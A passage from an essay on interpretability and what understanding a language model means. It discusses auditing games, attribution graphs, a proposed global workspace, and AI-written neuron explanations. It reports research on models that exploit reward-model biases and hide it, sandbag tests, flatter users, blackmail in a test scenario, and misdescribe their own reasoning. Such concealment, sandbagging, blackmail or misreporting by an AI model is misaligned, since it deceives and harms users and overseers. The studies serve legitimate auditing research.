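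Under both ARC's standard and de Regt's, just running the network doesn't count as understanding it. De Regt's standard depends on what a scientist can see without calculating, whereas ARC's would accept an explanation that only a computer could use, if it gave good estimates. Meeting ARC's standard would be excellent evidence that an explanation is correct, but the explanation might still not help anyone understand the network.

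### Looking for a planted flaw

In an *auditing game*, one team deliberately gives a model a flaw, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, programs that score answers during training. The model's training data included documents saying that these programs had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. The model learned to exploit such biases, including some it had never been trained to exploit, and to hide this.

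Four teams tried to find the model's hidden objective. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and read the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same problem to an automated investigator without access to the training data. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised the success rate to 42%.

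The auditors did less well in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other team could not reliably tell which. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based on their answers alone. Methods based on the models' internals were more promising but still not dependable. Training a model on a correct example of the task was the most effective way to recover its hidden ability. This sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

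*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, compares tools more systematically. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model without examining its internals. Some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't improve the investigator's results, because the investigator either didn't use them well or couldn't turn what they showed into a hypothesis.

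Hills or Stuart would expect a result like that, since both distinguish having an explanation from being able to use it. The result would make little sense if understanding only required having the right information.

However, an auditor can win these games without understanding the model, because winning requires only naming the hidden behaviour, not explaining how the model produces it. A lucky prompt can be enough, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from the rash without knowing anything about viruses. A harder version could require auditors to predict which new prompts will trigger the behaviour and what the model will do after a specified change to its internals. Auditors who had found the mechanism should do well at this, unlike those who had stumbled on the flaw.

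## How much of a large language model is understood, and by whom?

An auditor who finds a planted flaw and the mechanism behind it has explained one thing a language model does. The same model also translates, writes code and answers questions about history. Understanding the model as a whole, which philosophers call objectual understanding, requires grasping how its many mechanisms fit together. Correct findings about the parts didn't guarantee that understanding even for the small permutation networks.

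In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace mechanisms inside its own models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in cases such as rhyming, medical diagnosis and arithmetic.

### Adding 36 and 59

The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of the answer.

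1. Researchers train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's layers of ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder instead reproduces what the neurons pass on, using a few features at a time from a long list. The list for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. They run the model on a prompt with these features in place of the neurons. They copy the attention pattern from the original run and add back whatever the features got wrong, so the output matches exactly.
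3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity times the weight of the connection. If a feature receives 3 from one source and −1 from another, its total input is 2.
4. They remove whatever barely affects the answer. This typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and suppress or replace those groups in the original model to test the result.

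Lindsey and colleagues recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what the features do in arithmetic. The graph for 36 + 59 contained two parallel paths.

| | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the input | Add something near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Combines the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
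| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so the model had described the method taught in schools but used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add because training rewarded the right answers. People therefore can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

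The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting the volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps with addition in general and doesn't merely respond to the layout of a sum. How the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition is still unknown.

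### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the shortfall comes from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer test model on transcoder features without corrections, leaving out the easiest prompts, where the original model was at least 80% confident. On the remaining prompts, its most likely next word matched the original's 50% of the time. Adding the corrections makes the outputs match automatically, so that match isn't evidence that the graph and the model reach the answer in the same way. The graph also doesn't show what causes the corrections, so any path traced back to one stops there.

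The graphs also show what information the attention heads moved from one word to another, but not why the heads moved it. In one example, the test model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly continued with "DAG". The graph showed hardly any influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influenced where the heads attended, which the graph can't show. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit work by changing where other heads attend, so a graph of this kind would miss their role. Anthropic's researchers have since added a way to trace some of these effects, though many questions about attention remain open.

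The main check on the graph is to intervene on the original model, but some of the resulting agreement is automatic too. The procedure holds activity in earlier layers at the altered values, so the direct effects there have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to whether the model's answer changes as predicted. For instance, replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the capital the model named from Austin to Sacramento.

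They are also frank about what a fruitless search would prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If researchers look and find nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

### From many graphs to one model

A collection of graphs shows that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The model often chose a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it. Researchers found features for these planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

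Researchers found several mechanisms working at once in almost every prompt they studied. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan make "basketball" more likely, while the word "sport" in the question separately makes the names of sports more likely. To understand the whole model, we would need to know what determines which mechanisms take part and which one prevails.

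When the model completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9". Other features respond to the kind of expression and help pass the 9 on to the multiplication, so the model outputs "27". But each finding like this covers only one kind of prompt, and the graphs of these computations are hard to take in even after pruning, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues call this complexity their most consistent finding. It is roughly what Lillicrap and Kording expected when they doubted that trained networks have compact descriptions.

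Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new panel reads some of the earlier panels' notes and adds its own, and at the end the jury delivers a single verdict. The paper is about whether the model understands anything, but the comparison also applies to how well researchers understand the model. An observer could describe one juror's reasoning perfectly and still not know why the jury convicted, because that juror may not have affected the verdict. Removing the juror might not show whether they did, if others would have done the same work.

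### Explaining a model at work

Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The study of web agents by Aghzal and colleagues suggests one reason. Most successful circuit explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, like the sentences about Mary and John. Researchers could locate a few attention heads that mattered and write pairs of sentences that differed in only one respect.

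Neither was possible on live websites. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified individual neuron layers tenfold, the model produced invalid actions, but they differed from its natural mistakes. The natural mistakes were plausible names for things a page might have had, such as "Search make, model, or keyword", whereas the artificial ones included strings of zeros. To create matched pairs, they tried deleting the correct action from the list on the page, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time. An agent that takes a different step also reaches a different page, so the two runs can no longer be compared fairly. Ready-made sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided the mistakes.

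This was one model with one kind of fault. But its task was close to what people now use language models for, and methods that had worked on short, tidy prompts gave only a partial explanation.

### A claim about the whole model

Researchers can look for a form of organisation that the whole model shares, instead of collecting mechanisms one at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Anthropic's Claude models have one.

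The idea comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a small part of a language model's activity has a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

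To find it, they measured how small changes in activity at each layer affect the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change at this layer)

They could use J to calculate a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word at some point. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*, and they call activity that combines a few of these directions the *J-space*.

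Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes its output. More interestingly, the directions also represent intermediate steps that the model doesn't state. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6.

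| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reason with the J-space? | Exchange the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Can many processes read it? | Make the same exchange, such as France for China, in different questions about the same thing | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger exchange |
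| Does every task use it? | Exchange "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | Asked for an author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish |
| What is lost without it? | Suppress its ten strongest directions at each word | In the strongest version, two-step reasoning nearly disappeared, while judging whether a text was positive hardly suffered |

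The J-space finding tells us something about how a model's parts relate, which a collection of attribution graphs does not, but it leaves most of the model unexplained. The J-space typically holds about 25 directions at a time and accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic says the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. The lens also doesn't show how the model carries out a step. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order, but this doesn't reveal how the model added 4 and 17.

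### What would count against a workspace

The claim would be weakened if activity outside the J-space had the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. In a similar test on two-step questions, the figures were 61% and 28%, and the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. These results are strong because the smaller part could easily have mattered less.

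They also checked whether the "spider" direction contained the answer 8. If it had, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should have taken effect at the same depth in the model, but swapping the animals took effect earlier.

Other results are harder to use as tests. For example, exchanges of number words mostly failed. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens, which only finds directions for single vocabulary items, may miss how the model represents these numbers. Both are possible, but if researchers can always attribute a failed exchange to the lens, no failure will count as evidence against the workspace.

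The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space carries a similar risk of circularity. Some of the tasks the model could still do without the J-space are ones that people would also do without much thought, but others are less obviously automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could *define* an automatic task, for a language model, as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim can't be false. It would be better to classify the tasks first, on other grounds, and then see which ones the model can still do without the J-space.

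The comparison with the brain is looser than the name suggests. The theory describes separate processors that compete to enter the workspace and receive its contents through loops, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that a language model has no obvious equivalent of several of these features. They did find one resemblance when they fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected both countries roughly in proportion to the blend, but from about a third of the way through the layers, the activity settled on one country or the other.

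Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response. Critics therefore influenced the evidence before publication, which is valuable but doesn't replace an independent repetition of the experiments. The question in their title is a further one, because a model could have the organisation that Gurnee and colleagues describe without being conscious.

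The lens has already proved useful. In a scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers suppressed the directions for such words. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does. An auditor who read only the J-space would miss such a habit.

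### Almost nothing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In their view, engineers understand the training process but have almost no idea how the resulting billions of numbers produce intelligent behaviour. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge much of this in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of their 2025 papers, where they write that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

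It is hard to be more exact, because there is no agreed list of things to explain in a language model. A quarter of prompts, half of next words and a tenth of the variation in activity are all real measurements, but none is the percentage of a model that anyone understands. The answer also depends on what the understanding is for. Lindsey and colleagues call the present gaps "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that powerful models are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about safety, and by that standard they are close to right. They would be wrong if they meant that researchers can't explain anything a model does, because the account of addition is detailed and has passed some good tests.

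Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that researchers are studying models at the wrong level of detail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that nobody is likely to compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't study personality one neuron at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with high-level patterns across a network's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

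Williams and colleagues reply that this objection confuses mechanistic explanation with reductionism. On Craver's account, mechanisms exist at many levels, and we can explain how a heart pumps without describing its molecules. The reply is right about what "mechanism" means, and the workspace research illustrates it. Gurnee and colleagues began with words and whole layers rather than individual neurons, and still tested their claims by changing the model's internal activity.

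But the reply doesn't show that a useful higher level exists in every case, and where one does exist, somebody has to find it. Hendrycks and Hiscott face the same problem, because a top-down summary is also a compression, and Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the comparison with a gas applies to it too. If a network is too intricate for a short account of its mechanisms, a short account of its overall patterns may also leave out something important.

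"Bottom-up" can also mean starting without a hypothesis, which is what Lindsey and colleagues value about their method. A researcher who suspects that a model represents honesty can test for it directly, but hardly anyone would have thought to test for a feature that adds "something near 57".

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a division of labour in which interpretability is the biology of deep learning and a mathematical theory of training is its physics. The paper describes complexity as the main obstacle. Its theory would predict averages and other summary quantities, and the paper insists that the theory's statements should be unambiguous and quantitative. By that standard, a description such as "the sum is near 92" is vague. But a theory of averages might predict how often models of a certain size add correctly without explaining how any one of them does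 it.

### Understanding shared among researchers

None of these assessments specifies who has to understand the model. In a project described on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. One specialist may know how to train transcoders and another how attention heads behave, and perhaps nobody is an expert in everything an explanation relies on.

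Other sciences also rely on work that no one person could do alone. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He argued that either a person can know something when others hold the evidence, or it is the community as a whole that knows it. One could argue the same about understanding. A community that can explain a model's behaviour, predict the effect of a change and correct its own mistakes has the abilities that Hills lists, even if no single member has them all.

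The objection is that grasping a connection seems to require knowing both of the things it connects. Suppose one member of a household knows that the fridge gives off heat at the back, another knows that it cools the air at the front, and they never discuss it. They could still try to cool the kitchen by leaving the fridge door open. Between them they have the facts, but it would be odd to say that the household understands its fridge.

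The members of the household don't communicate, but a research community can. Roughly a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of the kind of group that the permutation networks learned. The proof runs to thousands of pages. Specialists have since written outlines that show how the pieces depend on one another and whom to consult about each, so it seems fair to say that this community understands the proof. Interpretability researchers have something like an outline for modular addition in small networks, though they dispute the details. For a large language model, they have case studies and one disputed sketch of the whole, so dividing the work among them can't yet make up for what is missing.

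### Explanations that no person has followed

Researchers already use other models to do much of the labelling of a network's parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

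Better systems may produce better explanations, and they could also work out how the parts combine. If one of them wrote a million-page account of a whole language model that correctly predicted the result of every intervention anyone tried, would the model be understood?

The argument for counting the account as understanding is that it would let people foresee and repair failures, and that it could meet ARC's standard. We already rely on instruments and on experts whose reasoning we can't follow. If understanding is an ability, it seems arbitrary to deny it to a system because it isn't a person.

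Mathematicians had a similar debate about the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof didn't help them see why four colours are enough. People could likewise have excellent reason to believe a million-page account of a language model, much as Grimm had excellent reason to believe his mechanic about the ignition switch, without the account helping them see why the model works as it does.

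Perhaps the AI system that wrote the account understands the model even if we don't. The addition example is a reason for caution, since Claude 3.5 Haiku fluently explained a process that hadn't taken place. Haiku was describing itself, and researchers can test claims about another network by intervening on it, but Queloz and Beckmann identify a more general problem. We expect a person who explains something well to be good at predicting and controlling it too, because in people these abilities usually go together. In a language model they may depend on separate mechanisms. An AI system that explains a network convincingly might still be poor at predicting what would happen if the network changed, so we would have to test each ability separately.

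Even if such a system passed every test, its understanding would not become ours. Lindsey and colleagues found that their raw graphs were of little use until they built an interactive display for exploring them, and they write that "interpretability is ultimately a human project". This may not matter for some purposes. A bridge inspector can rely on a stress calculation that nobody has checked by hand if people understand the program well enough to know when to trust it. Similarly, a program that checks a mathematical proof can be short enough for one person to read, however long the proof is. Checking an explanation in words, such as "the sum is near 92", with such a program is harder because somebody first has to decide what counts as near.
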